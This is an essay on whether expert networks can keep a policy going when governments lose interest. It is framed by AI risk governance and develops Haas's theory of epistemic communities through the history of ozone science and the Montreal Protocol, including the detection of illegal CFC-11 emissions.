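# Can expert networks carry AI risk governance when governments lose interest?

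## What is an expert network, and what would it mean for one to carry a policy?

An expert network is a group of specialists who work together on a policy problem, often across institutions and countries. Atmospheric chemists, fisheries biologists, nuclear physicists and central bankers have all formed them. Governments rely on these networks to take measurements, explain the results and sometimes draft the rules. But governments may lose interest in a policy they once championed, because an election changes who holds office or other problems take priority. Can the specialists then keep the policy going until governments return to it, or even if they never do?

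The question arises for AI because researchers outside government do much of the work of testing advanced models and judging their dangers, while governments' interest in those dangers fell in 2025 and only partly returned in 2026. Unless researchers can sustain a policy through such a period, a government's loss of interest may undo years of work rather than do limited damage.

### Epistemic communities

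Most research on the subject starts from the political scientist Peter Haas. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, set out the idea of an epistemic community: "a network of professionals with recognized expertise and competence in a particular domain", whose knowledge also gives them standing to speak on policy. Members may come from different disciplines, and they need not be natural scientists. They do have four things in common:

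1. Values: shared principles that give them a reason to act at all.
2. Causal beliefs: a shared account of what produces the problem, and so of which policies would work on it.
3. Tests of validity: agreement among themselves on how to weigh evidence.
4. A policy enterprise: a common set of practical problems to which they apply their skills, in the belief that people will be better off for it.

Cholera shows why the causal part matters. For much of the nineteenth century, scientists disagreed about whether a microbe or foul vapours caused the disease. Governments could adopt international sanitary guidelines only after scientists settled on the microbe in the 1890s, according to *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross 2013), the best-known revision of the framework. The delegates at earlier meetings presumably all wanted to prevent epidemics, but without an agreed explanation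 they had no good way to choose between cleaning up the water and cleaning up the air.

Haas uses the combination of features to distinguish epistemic communities from other groups. Economists as a profession share methods and habits of explanation but want different policies. A subgroup, such as the Keynesians who helped design the postwar monetary system, can also share an aim. Members of a campaigning movement share an aim but may not agree on causes, and legislators may agree on neither.

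Haas distinguishes epistemic communities most sharply from interest groups. If new evidence undermined an epistemic community's causal beliefs, its members would withdraw from the policy debate, whereas an interest group would continue because its aim never depended on those beliefs. M. J. Peterson's study of whaling, in the same special issue, describes a dispute that involved all the types: whale scientists, managers of the whaling industry, and environmentalists who lobbied as a coalition. Haas's example of an expert who kept personal views separate from professional judgment is C. Everett Koop, the US surgeon general in the 1980s, who opposed abortion on personal grounds but resisted political pressure to oppose it on medical ones.

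Nobody can run this test on demand, because evidence that flatly refutes a whole community's beliefs is rare. When it does appear, clever people have plenty of room to reinterpret it. A weaker test, which is easier to apply, is whether a network's advice changed when evidence went against the policy it preferred.

Other scholars doubt the concept itself, and Cross collects their objections. Ronald Krebs suspects that members may be using their expertise to advance their careers or their own country's interests. Claire Dunlop objects that Haas never settled which of the four features best explains what a community wants. She and James Sebenius also argue that experts cannot get far without joining a political coalition, and then they bargain like everyone else. That last objection seems the most serious for periods when governments lose interest, because a coalition needs partners in power.

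Haas acknowledges that a community of experts can agree and still be wrong, and he cites Stephen Van Evera's work on the faith in offensive warfare that European armies shared before 1914.

An "expert network" is any group of specialists working together on a policy problem, whether or not it meets Haas's definition of an epistemic community. This looser term is safer for AI researchers, because whether they meet that definition is open to dispute.

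### How experts gain influence

In Haas's account, officials turn to specialists when they don't know how some physical or social process works, such as what a chemical does in the stratosphere or which deployments make a nuclear war more likely. Ministers are also always unsure what their rivals intend, but they have rules of thumb for that. Officials often act out of habit and don't notice their ignorance until there is a crisis, which specialists sometimes cause themselves by publishing a finding that reaches the news. Political scientists call a sudden, visible event of this sort a focusing event. It also disrupts politics, because leaders can no longer tell who their allies will be or which position will keep them in office. They then consider advice they would have ignored in an ordinary year.

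The experts then interpret the problem by explaining what causes what, tracing how a decision in one area will affect another, and helping officials work out what their country stands to gain or lose. Some also draft the policy options. Haas stresses that experts gain power by leaving options out, because politicians still make the choice, but from a list the experts have already shortened.

In the last step, members of the community take posts in ministries, regulatory agencies, advisory committees and the secretariats of international organisations (the permanent staff who run them), and bring their views with them. Haas thinks the use of knowledge in policy depends on whether the people who hold it can gain and exercise bureaucratic power. He also makes a claim directly relevant to lulls in government interest, that once institutions have set a pattern of cooperation, it may continue even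 after the distribution of power among states would no longer be enough to produce it.

The process is less tidy than that sequence suggests. Leaders also consult experts for poor reasons: to justify a policy they have already chosen, to put off a decision, or to have someone to blame. Haas accepts this but adds that a community of experts brought in for show may still end up influencing the politicians who consulted it. Experts can also become redundant once they succeed. William Drake and Kalypso Nicolaïdis studied the specialists who persuaded governments to treat services, such as banking and telecommunications, as something countries trade. Governments had not used the phrase "trade in services" before, and once they accepted the idea, the specialists' influence declined.

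Haas writes that power limits any expert community, whose reach remains "conditioned and bounded" by international and national structures. John Ikenberry's study of the economists who shaped the postwar settlement, in the same collection, illustrates the limit. Those experts could agree only in areas at some distance from the political fight. Earlier research on scientists in American government had found that their effect on policy was slight and short-lived. When specialists split into camps, politicians tend to settle the issue on political grounds. Expert consensus can also end cooperation. Experts on international commodity agreements came to agree that the schemes would bring no joint gains, and the attempt to coordinate collapsed.

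Three years later Haas wrote *Learning to Learn* with his father, Ernst Haas, who had brought the idea of epistemic communities into the study of international relations. The paper (Haas and Haas, 1995) is more specific about whose power counts. It argues that international bodies change course when a coalition of dominant states adopts the experts' ideas, and that the votes of many weak states are not enough. Haas and Haas thought such change was rare, and guessed that an order resting on expert consensus might stay stable for perhaps a decade, since no consensus goes unchallenged for long.

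These arguments lead to opposite predictions about what happens when governments lose interest. If governments seek advice because of uncertainty and shocks, a calm and inattentive government should want less of it, and experts should lose influence as the issue fades. But if their influence comes from posts and procedures, it should last. Haas does not settle which prediction is right, which is unsurprising because he built the theory mainly to explain how cooperation starts.

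### Four ways for a government to lose interest

A government can lose interest in a policy, turn hostile to it, leave the body that runs it, or stay in that body and obstruct it.

The American economist Anthony Downs gave the classic description of how public attention fades. His 1972 essay *Up and Down with Ecology* proposed that attention to a domestic problem goes through a five-stage cycle. At first the problem exists, and specialists may know it well, but the public has not noticed it. The public then discovers it with alarm and feels euphoric confidence that society can fix it quickly. Next, people realise what real progress would cost, and interest then gradually declines. In the final stage, the problem gets only sporadic attention. Downs expected this to happen to problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit many others, and are no longer exciting.

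He based the cycle on his own perception of the environmental debate, and he was vague about what governments do while it runs. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, looked for it in changes to the organisation of the US federal government. They coded 2,071 events between March 1933 and July 1982 in which the government created, replaced or abolished a federal body. Almost every policy area had a clear peak: defence in the 1940s, welfare and transport in the 1960s, energy and the environment in the 1970s. Activity then fell, but in the areas where they could compare both sides of a peak, it was on average 66 percent higher after the peak than before. Few of the bodies from a peak disappeared without a successor; more were replaced. In commerce, for instance, replacements made up 38 percent of events in the 1930s and 76 percent in the 1940s.

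The evidence is suggestive but has weaknesses. Peters and Hogwood admit that reorganizing offices is only a rough measure of concern about a problem. Their transport figures barely rise, with about 20 events in each of the three periods before the peak and 22 in the period after it, which covers more than a decade because it runs to mid-1982. Public works fell from 16 events in the 1930s to none in the 1970s. Still, the general pattern is favorable to Haas's view. Agencies generally outlast the enthusiasm that created them, so experts who joined while enthusiasm was high can keep their positions after it fades.

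A hostile government differs from an uninterested one because it is paying attention. Around 2000, South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, listened to dissident scientists who denied that HIV causes AIDS, and the political scientist Jeremy Youde later wrote of a "counter-epistemic community" there. A hostile government may look for rival experts as well as ignore the established ones.

A state that leaves an international body does so openly, as Japan did when it left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling. The state takes its money, data and obligations with it, but the remaining members can carry on without its consent. Obstruction is harder to see because the budget and membership list still look healthy while decisions stop. For example, Russia and China have for years blocked new marine reserves in the commission that manages fishing around Antarctica,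 where every member has to agree.

Each kind would probably hurt an expert network differently. Fading should gradually reduce its resources, and hostility should eliminate posts and perhaps damage its reputation. A walkout should hurt most where one country paid for most of the work. Obstruction should matter most in an intergovernmental panel, an assessment body whose member governments must approve its budget, schedule and summaries. Governments mix these and can move from one to another within a term of office.

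### Five jobs

"Carrying" a policy is a vague phrase. A network can look very successful or useless depending on which part of the policy one looks at, so it helps to split the work into five jobs.

| Job | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Measuring the problem year after year | Ground stations in Antarctica record how much ozone lies overhead |
| Assessment | Stating jointly what experts know, for use in decisions | The UN's climate panel reviews the published science every few years |
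| Keeping the issue on the agenda | Making sure that officials and the public do not forget it | Scientists from both Cold War blocs met at the Pugwash conferences to discuss nuclear weapons |
| Setting standards | Working out what safe or acceptable conduct would be | Fisheries biologists calculate how much cod boats can take without running down the stock |
| Binding behaviour | Getting people to comply when it costs them something | The Montreal Protocol obliges countries to phase out chemicals that destroy ozone |

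For each job, the questions are who did it before and after governments lost interest, who paid, and whether the work got worse, came later or became less widely trusted. A network that did all five jobs on its own would be carrying the policy in full. A more modest network would keep the measurements running and the standards current, so that a government that changes its mind does not have to start from nothing.

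The jobs differ in how much they need a state. Monitoring needs instruments and steady money, which can come from anywhere but has often come from public budgets. Standards are more open to outsiders than people tend to assume. Cross reviews work by John Braithwaite and Peter Drahos on business regulation, in which bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union write rules that are already complete when they reach legislators. Jean-Christophe Graz and Andreas Nölke likewise found private groups, from professional associations to credit rating agencies, setting rules that others accept as legitimate. Binding behaviour is different because firms have to choose to abide by these rules, and a company that follows a standard only while it is convenient is not bound by it. Experts can make defection embarrassing, and they can sometimes persuade a customer or an insurer to insist on compliance,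 but they cannot fine anybody.

That would make binding behaviour the task experts are least able to do alone. We can test this against the histories of ozone, climate, fisheries and arms control.

### Predictions the cases can fail

Scholars have proposed many conditions under which experts get their way. A network or its designers can influence five of them.

In a later paper, *When Does Power Listen to Truth?* (2004), Haas asked why politicians take up some science and ignore the rest. His answer centered on "usable knowledge", meaning accurate information in a form that policymakers can act on. It has to be credible to other experts, legitimate in the eyes of the people it affects, and relevant to a decision that someone faces. Even an excellent study fails the last test if it arrives after the vote. Haas also argued that scientists should be partly insulated from politics, because they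 do best when they reach consensus away from political pressure and then take it to politicians. If a panel's funder picks its members or edits its findings, opponents can easily dismiss it.

Cross adds the condition of cohesion. Much of the literature had asked whether an epistemic community existed in a field. Cross asks how strong it is, and measures that by how its members were selected and trained, how often and how well they meet, what professional norms they hold, and whether they have a common culture. The evidence comes largely from the European Union. Ambassadors there receive instructions from their capitals and could bargain hard for them, but they tend instead to persuade their capitals to accept the common position. Senior military officials with orders that would break a consensus often stay away from the meeting and send a deputy to read the orders out. Expertise without those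 bonds is not enough. In *The Limits of Epistemic Communities*, Cross (2015) looked at the European Defence Agency and the EU Intelligence Analysis Centre, both full of high-level security specialists, and concluded that neither was an epistemic community.

Put as predictions about what happens when governments lose interest, the five conditions come out like this:

1. Consensus. Networks whose members agree on the causes of a problem keep their influence, and divided ones lose it. A united network that governments ignored anyway would count against this.
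2. Independence from sponsors. Networks that choose their own members and write their own findings outlast those that answer to the governments paying for them. A captive panel that kept its authority, or an independent one that nobody missed, would count against it.
3. Access to decision makers. Networks with people inside ministries, agencies and secretariats do better than networks that can only publish. An outside group that kept a policy moving without friends in office would be a counterexample.
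4. Usable knowledge. Influence lasts longer where experts produce results that fit a decision, such as a number, a limit or a ranking of options. Counterexamples would be advice in exactly that form which governments regularly overruled.
5. Professional cohesion. Networks with common training, frequent meetings and a sense of common purpose last longer than loose ones. A close-knit community that broke up as soon as its funding stopped would count against Cross.

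These are all claims about what is more likely, so a single contrary case weakens a prediction without refuting it. If a condition is missing from most of the successes, there is strong reason to doubt that it matters.

Some of the predictions conflict, and we can learn the most from the cases where they do. The most obvious conflict is between access and independence. Cross sees no difficulty with experts inside government, since they already have access, and notes that the US government first selected the arms control community that Emanuel Adler studied. Haas, writing in 2004, would want to know who could dismiss them. A network deep inside the state should do well when attention merely fades, but badly when a hostile government starts replacing staff. Cohesion can also be a weakness, because colleagues who avoid breaking a consensus in public may also avoid saying that it is wrong. The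 network would then fail Haas's withdrawal test without anyone noticing.

Haas and Cross also disagree about when expert networks influence policy. Haas looks for influence after shocks and treats quiet years mostly as a wait. Cross regards uncertainty as the normal state of international affairs, and thinks that established communities shape policy gradually all the time. On this view, a network needs to build its reputation before a crisis to have influence during one. If Cross is right, networks that kept meeting and publishing through a lull should have had more say at the next focusing event than those that had to reassemble.

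The four histories are not equally hard tests. According to the policy scholars Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith, whose work Cross summarises, experts persuade more easily when the issue concerns natural systems and when respected quantitative data exist. Ozone, climate and fisheries all meet these conditions, at least in principle. Other factors also shaped policy in these areas, such as the price of a substitute chemical or the number of fishing jobs in a minister's district, and it is easy to credit experts with their effects. Arms control deals with what rival governments intend, and those governments keep most of the data secret, so a network that kept its influence there would have done so with fewer of the usual advantages.

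## How did ozone scientists outlast an uninterested American government?

In the early 1980s the Reagan White House did not want new limits on the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but in 1987 Reagan approved a treaty to halve their production. Atmospheric scientists, who had pressed for limits since 1974, deserve much of the credit. But they had an advantage, because only part of the American government had lost interest. NASA kept paying for research, and officials at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the State Department worked towards a treaty that several of Reagan's cabinet members did not want.

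### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of two. It makes up less than one part per million of the atmosphere, and most of it lies more than six miles up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise damage DNA and cause skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which chemists invented in the 1930s, are not flammable, corrosive or toxic. Manufacturers put them in refrigerators, spray cans, insulating foam and the fluids that clean circuit boards.

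CFCs damage the ozone layer because they are so stable. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where harsher ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. A free chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen and chlorine monoxide. When the chlorine monoxide meets a single oxygen atom, the two oxygen atoms bond and release the chlorine to react again, so one chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

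Richard Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator of the ozone treaty, stressed in his Senate testimony, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, that nobody had set out to condemn CFCs. In 1973, Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone were studying exhaust from NASA rockets when they worked out that chlorine could set off a chain reaction that destroys ozone. They thought the stratosphere contained very little chlorine. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, found that CFCs would carry large amounts of it there. Their *Nature* paper got little publicity until they presented the work to the American Chemical Society that September.

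### A quick success, then a lull

American policy moved fast at first. In 1975 a federal task force reported that CFCs were a legitimate cause for concern and that, unless new evidence removed the concern, the country should restrict them to uses that did not release them into the air. The government relied heavily on the National Academy of Sciences to assess the science, according to Rabin's *Ozone Depletion Revisited*. In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to let the EPA regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to endanger health by altering the stratosphere. The agency did not have to prove damage first. In 1978 the government banned CFCs in most spray cans.

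CFCs were easy to replace in spray cans because other propellants already existed. In 1979, the RAND Corporation and an Academy committee each estimated how much of its remaining CFC use the United States could give up at any price. RAND put the maximum at 25 percent and the Academy at 50 percent. Edward Parson, in *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that these estimates were pessimistic because the engineers who understood the uses of CFCs worked for the companies that used or made them, and nobody outside could contradict them with authority.

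In October 1980 the EPA announced that it was considering wider rules on CFCs, and called CFC emissions a significant and increasing threat to health. Reagan won the presidency a month later, and the agency did not pursue the proposal.

The changing official estimates of the danger made it easier for the government to lose interest. In 1976 the Academy calculated that continued CFC use would eventually destroy 7.5 percent of the ozone layer. In 1979 it raised the figure to 16.5 percent, though a British government report described such estimates as of doubtful significance (Jacobs, 1980, *New assessments of ozone depletion*, *Physics Today*). The Academy then lowered its estimate to between 5 and 9 percent in 1982 and between 2 and 4 percent in 1984. Laboratories had remeasured the speed of key reactions, and the results of the models, which had to handle about 150 reactions, changed with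 each correction. A minister who had followed the estimates for eight years could reasonably have concluded that the scientists didn't know how much ozone would be lost.

The falling figures are a fair test of the network's honesty, because Haas expects an epistemic community to respond when evidence turns against its position. The Academy's scientists published estimates that weakened the case for regulation, and the EPA later cited newer research to explain why it had put off a decision. Scientists who wanted controls did not give up, which was defensible because the Academy's estimates assumed that emissions would stay level. World production had dipped after the spray-can ban but was growing again by several percent a year.

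### Who kept the issue alive

NASA had its own reasons to study the stratosphere, since its rockets flew through it. Benedick recalls that most of the early research money came from NASA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) as part of their space-related work. A White House uninterested in CFCs therefore had no particular reason to stop the research. Robert Watson, a British scientist who managed NASA's upper-atmosphere research, used his position to change how scientists reported their findings. Until then, each country had assessed the evidence for itself, and the American and British reports disagreed.

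In 1984 NASA and NOAA organised a joint assessment with the World Meteorological Organization, the United Nations Environment Programme, the German research ministry and the European Commission, among others. About 150 scientists spent more than a year producing *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, a three-volume report of nearly 1,100 pages. Governments that distrusted American figures would now have to dispute a report that their own scientists had helped to write.

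UNEP kept diplomats working on ozone. Its director, the Egyptian microbiologist Mostafa Tolba, wanted a treaty, and in March 1985 governments meeting in Vienna signed one that committed them to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs. According to *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), a student essay that draws on Benedick's book of the same name, the United States and its allies introduced a last-minute resolution telling UNEP to reopen talks and aim for a binding agreement by 1987. European industry opposed this deadline and many governments had little enthusiasm for it, but Tolba pressed for the resolution, and Denmark, West Germany and the Netherlands helped to carry it.

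American officials could do this because some of them already agreed with the scientists. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart of the people Haas counted as members, lists the scientists Rowland, Molina and Watson, but also Tolba, Benedick, his superior John Negroponte at the State Department, and Lee Thomas, who took charge of the EPA in 1985. This is a problem for Haas, because if the head of the regulator belongs to the expert community, the claim that experts persuaded the regulator is partly true by definition. It would be more careful to say that a network of scientists and officials, some with the power to act, got the rest of the government to follow.

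The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, sued the EPA in November 1984. The EPA had said in print in 1980 that CFCs endangered health, and NRDC argued that the Clean Air Act required the agency to regulate anything it believed to be such a danger. An alliance of CFC companies joined the case as a defendant. NRDC and the EPA settled, and in May 1986 a judge approved a timetable that required the agency to propose rules, or explain why it would not, by May 1987, and to make a final decision that November. The court later moved the dates to December 1987 and August 1988.

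The order set a deadline for the EPA's decision without dictating its content, but it was still hard to escape. State Department lawyers advised in June 1987 that a decision to do nothing would probably not survive a challenge, because officials had said on the record that the risk was large. *Evaluation of Litigation Risks in Relation to Government Decisions* (Colson, 1987) endorsed that view. A statement from the last months of the Carter administration, backed by a 1977 statute, was constraining Reagan's EPA seven years later, which no scientist could have achieved alone.

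The network and its allies kept three of the five jobs going through the lull: monitoring, assessment and keeping the issue on the agenda. They could not produce new standards or impose new obligations on companies, and the spray-can ban stayed in force only because it was already law.

### The ozone hole

In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that the ozone over their station at Halley Bay each September and October had fallen to about 40 percent below its 1960s level. They had a long record from ground instruments, but had hesitated to publish because the result seemed too fantastic. Far more expensive American and Japanese satellites had flown over the same region for years, but, as Benedick tells it, their software rejected readings so far below what the models predicted.

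The dates suggest that the story began before the ozone hole, the focusing event where popular accounts tend to start. NASA's joint assessment, the NRDC lawsuit and the Vienna resolution all came before Farman's paper reported the hole. By then, governments had scheduled a negotiation, a court case was under way, and 150 scientists were already writing an agreed account of the evidence. This fits Cross's view, that networks build their influence in quiet years, better than the view that they wait for a shock.

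Negotiators did not officially rely on the Antarctic ozone hole, because nobody could yet explain it. Models had not predicted it, and most scientists treated it as an anomaly that might have natural causes. Thirty years of measurements had shown no clear loss of ozone over the latitudes where most people live.

The British government, which opposed strict controls, stopped funding the Antarctic team in the year it published its findings. Benedick attributes this to "obvious political motives", though he negotiated against the British and is not a neutral source. The American chemical manufacturers' association made up the shortfall. It hoped the research would clear its members' product, but wanted an answer either way. The episode shows that a monitoring programme is vulnerable when one ministry pays for it, and that an interested party can sometimes be an acceptable sponsor if it wants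 to know the truth and does not control the findings.

### Why DuPont and Reagan changed their minds

In 1986 DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, said it would support international rules to cap the growth of emissions. Falkner writes in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that this alone broke the industry's united front. That September the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which represented about 500 American companies that made or used CFCs, also accepted international controls.

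The companies had read the scientific assessments, and growing scientific agreement was one reason they changed position. They also had commercial reasons. DuPont had spent about $70 million on research into substitutes in the late 1970s and could expect to lead a market in replacements, while CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue. The lawsuit probably mattered as well, because American firms might face domestic rules that their European competitors would escape, whereas a treaty would bind both.

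The last serious obstacle was inside the administration. Declassified documents in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan, Climate Hero* (2024) show a bitter dispute in the first half of 1987. The State Department and the EPA wanted a freeze on CFCs, then a 20 percent cut, then an automatic further cut of 30 percent. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel, with allies in the Commerce Department and the budget office, opposed the 30 percent cut and tried to reopen the question of whether the science justified any cut. According to Benedick, opponents suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses, and they tried to have him removed as negotiator.

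The treaty's supporters then got the argument they needed from the president's Council of Economic Advisers, which had started out sceptical. In May 1987 it estimated that the freeze and the first cut would prevent about 992,900 American deaths, and the second cut another 78,700. For the freeze and first cut, the benefits came to roughly 100 times the cost. Meanwhile the Senate had voted 80 to 2 for a prompt cut of at least half, and the State Department noted in a memo that the pending court case could force the EPA to regulate alone if the talks failed.

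On June 18, after a meeting with the cabinet members involved, Reagan wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers." Within a week he had initialed every option that the State Department and the EPA supported. The National Security Archive says that what happened in between is something of a mystery. Benedick credits the hard lobbying of Secretary of State George Shultz. The economists must have helped, and conservatives in the White House were weak that month because of the Iran-Contra scandal. Scientists probably influenced the decision indirectly. The economists could estimate the deaths only because atmospheric scientists and health researchers had worked out how CFCs lead to skin cancer.

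In *Ozone Protection Negotiations*, Negroponte (1987) credited Tolba's leadership in Geneva that spring with bringing governments close to agreement. Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It froze production of five CFCs, then halved it over about ten years, and it limited halons, related chemicals that firefighters use.

### How much of this was the experts' doing?

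Haas argued that the ozone community deserved most of the credit. His *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992) draws on files from UNEP and the State Department and on more than thirty-five interviews he held in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi between 1988 and 1990. In his account, members of the community gathered the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and used methods ranging from persuading individuals to the "capture of various decision-making channels". He thought they mattered most because they changed the positions of the United States and DuPont. Once those two had changed position, other governments and firms faced different circumstances, whatever they thought of the chemistry.

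The timing supports him, especially for the years before 1985, when nobody else had much reason to push. But his evidence is weakened because many of the people with the most to say about the community's influence were its members, speaking just after a famous victory. The British case also limits the claim, since Britain had first-rate ozone scientists, including the discoverers of the hole, yet its government resisted controls until after the treaty. Experts changed policy where they had access to officials with authority.

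The political scientist Karen Litfin, in *Ozone Discourses* (1994), thought Haas's account was incomplete. According to *Science backs the politically correct*, India Environment Portal's review of the book, Litfin sees knowledge and power as shaping each other, so the framing and interpretation of findings matter as much as who holds them. In the 1987 dispute, for example, Hodel's side and the State Department had the same reports, but Hodel's side described an unproven theory about a distant layer of gas, while the State Department described cancer deaths that could become impossible to prevent by the time the theory was proven.

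Litfin also gives weight to the ozone hole, which negotiators had officially set aside, because it made precaution look sensible even before anyone understood the hole. This helps explain why the treaty came when the Academy's latest estimate of future depletion was the lowest it had published, which Haas's account handles badly. If governments had followed the best available estimate, they would have acted in 1979.

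In *Ozone and climate governance* (2018), the sociologist Reiner Grundmann disputes both that science drove ozone policy and that governments needed scientists to agree. The early history partly supports him, since the United States banned CFC spray cans while British and American assessors still disagreed. But that was one country's decision about a product that was easy to give up. A shared assessment probably mattered much more for a treaty that required concessions from Britain, France, Japan and the Soviet Union.

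### Tightening the treaty

The Montreal Protocol was too weak to save the ozone layer. Two weeks after the signing, scientists on an expedition to Antarctica announced the worst seasonal loss yet, along with high levels of chlorine. In March 1988 an international panel under NASA and NOAA reported that ozone had also thinned over North America, Europe and other populated regions between 1969 and 1986, and blamed CFCs and halons. Chlorine in the stratosphere had reached about three parts per billion and had to fall to two for the Antarctic layer to recover, so even a freeze would have made the hole permanent.

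The treaty's drafters expected to revise it. Governments set up panels of independent experts on atmospheric science, environmental effects, technology and economics, and later merged the technology and economics panels. In *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change*, Canan, Andersen and colleagues (2015) write that the advice went to governments "unedited and uncensored for political convenience". This is an insider's account, since Stephen Andersen helped run the technology panel, but Parson, who was not writing as a member, agrees that the panels chose their own participants and wrote their reports with little political oversight.

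Falkner argues that companies shaped what happened next more than scientists did. He calls their influence "technological power" because whoever decides which substitutes to develop also decides what governments believe they can safely ban. DuPont endorsed a complete phase-out within days of the March 1988 report. Its managers credited the science, which fits Haas's account. Falkner replies that the report contained no policy recommendations, and that most of the industries that used CFCs still insisted the Montreal cuts were enough. The following table, which draws on Falkner's history, compares the treaty's deadlines for industrial countries with what companies and panels had said beforehand.

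| Meeting | What governments agreed on CFCs | What companies or panels had already said |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Cut by half over about ten years | DuPont supported a cap on growth |
| London, 1990 | End production by 2000 | DuPont backed a full phase-out in 1988, and the German producer Hoechst set itself a 1995 target in 1989 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End most production by 1996 | The technology panel found in 1991 that nearly all use could stop between 1995 and 1997 |

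In 1987 governments demanded more than the industry had offered, but after that they mostly ratified what leading firms and engineers had already found possible. Electronics makers, who had called CFC-113 essential for cleaning circuit boards, found other ways to clean them or stopped needing to. World use of the chemical fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. Falkner's account also best explains where the treaty stayed weak. DuPont and other producers had invested in HCFCs, substitutes that damage ozone less than CFCs do, and they and the makers of air conditioners won years of extra time for HCFCs. In the United States, car makers even got the government to ask DuPont to keep producing CFCs for a year longer than it had planned.

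Some writers give technology most of the credit. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* traces the decisive advances to long before the Montreal Protocol. In comments reproduced in the blog post *Lost in Ozone Again* (2011), Parson calls the idea that a substitute was already available "simply wrong". The evidence in Falkner's chapter supports him. Chemists knew in the 1970s which compounds might replace CFCs, but as late as 1988 the industry did not expect to sell HFC-134a, the main substitute for refrigerators, before 1993. DuPont began selling it sooner because it was racing its competitors for a market that the treaty had created.

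Parson's own explanation focuses on the technology panel. The panel recruited engineers mostly from companies that used CFCs, grouped them by product, and at first excluded CFC producers because negotiators did not trust them. Members had overlapping skills and conflicting commercial interests, so they could catch each other's exaggerations. They repeatedly found that companies could cut CFC use further and faster than expected.

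The comparison with 1979 is the most useful evidence in this debate, because the subject and much of the industry were the same. RAND and the Academy had asked companies to help design rules that might never come, so the companies had every reason to say nothing could be done. In 1989 the companies already faced a 50 percent cut, and they sent their best people because they needed the answers themselves. Expert standard-setting worked in this case after governments had imposed binding limits, which is the reverse of the order one might expect. It has also failed where users stood to gain little. Farmers who relied on the fumigant methyl bromide delayed its phase-out for years with the backing of the American, Canadian and Australian governments.

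### How monitors caught an illegal producer

The best demonstration of what the network can do came three decades after Montreal. Governments had banned all production of CFC-11, a gas once used to make insulating foam, from 2010. Old refrigerators and buildings still leaked it, but scientists expected the amount in the air to fall steadily. In 2018 a NOAA team reported that it was falling more slowly than expected (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*).

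The reasoning starts from simple bookkeeping. If *B* is the total amount of the gas in the air and *τ* is the average time a molecule survives there, emissions in a year are

*E* = Δ*B* + *B*/*τ*

that is, the change in the total plus whatever sunlight destroyed. In round numbers, the air holds five million tonnes of CFC-11 and loses about 2 percent of it, or 100,000 tonnes, a year. If the total falls by only 40,000 tonnes, then 60,000 tonnes must have entered from somewhere. Stephen Montzka's team found that the rate of decline had been constant from 2002 to 2012 and had then dropped by about half.

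Changes in the winds could have caused some of that, and the team's more detailed models confirmed that emissions had increased but suggested that the increase might be as little as half what the simple sum implied. Two other measurements pointed to a real source. The gap between northern and southern hemisphere concentrations had widened, as it would if someone in the north were releasing more. And at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 had begun to rise and fall together with other industrial gases in air arriving from eastern Asia. NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol* reports that emissions in 2014 to 2016 were more than 13,000 tonnes a year, or about 25 percent, above the 2002 to 2012 average.

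Finding the source took a second network, the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE), which confirmed the result with its own instruments in 2019, according to the German science news service idw. Its partners have stations in South Korea and Japan, downwind of China. When CFC-11 spiked there, scientists used weather models to work out where the air had been. They traced at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. Nobody has firmly located the rest, because large parts of the world have no station downwind of them. Separately, campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a charity, had found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the gas.

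The Chinese government then cracked down on production, according to Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise*. Global emissions of CFC-11 fell by 18,000 tonnes, or 26 percent, between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes. In *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, Park, Prinn, Rigby and colleagues (2021) estimated that the stock of the gas in the region's foam and equipment was up to 112,000 tonnes larger than before 2013, and much of that will still leak out. They nevertheless thought the world had avoided any substantial delay to the ozone layer's recovery, "perhaps" because of the prompt reports and the Chinese response.

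Under the treaty, each country reports its own production, and those reports had shown nothing wrong. The scientists could prove that somebody was cheating and say roughly where, which made denial difficult. But they could not close a factory, so if Beijing had ignored the findings, other governments would have had to act.

The scientists relied on government money. NOAA, a US government agency, ran the network that found the anomaly, and Montzka and colleagues thank partners including Harvard, the Scripps Institution of Oceanography and the Australian and Canadian governments' research agencies for help at the sampling sites. NASA links three of its research programmes to the 2021 paper by Park and colleagues. Having two networks check each other's results is a sound design, but American federal money supports both.

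That dependence became more worrying in 2025, when the Trump administration proposed eliminating NOAA's research office, which includes the laboratory where Montzka's team works, in its 2026 budget request. Congress decides budgets and could refuse. Canan and colleagues had already warned that the founders of the ozone regime were retiring and needed successors.

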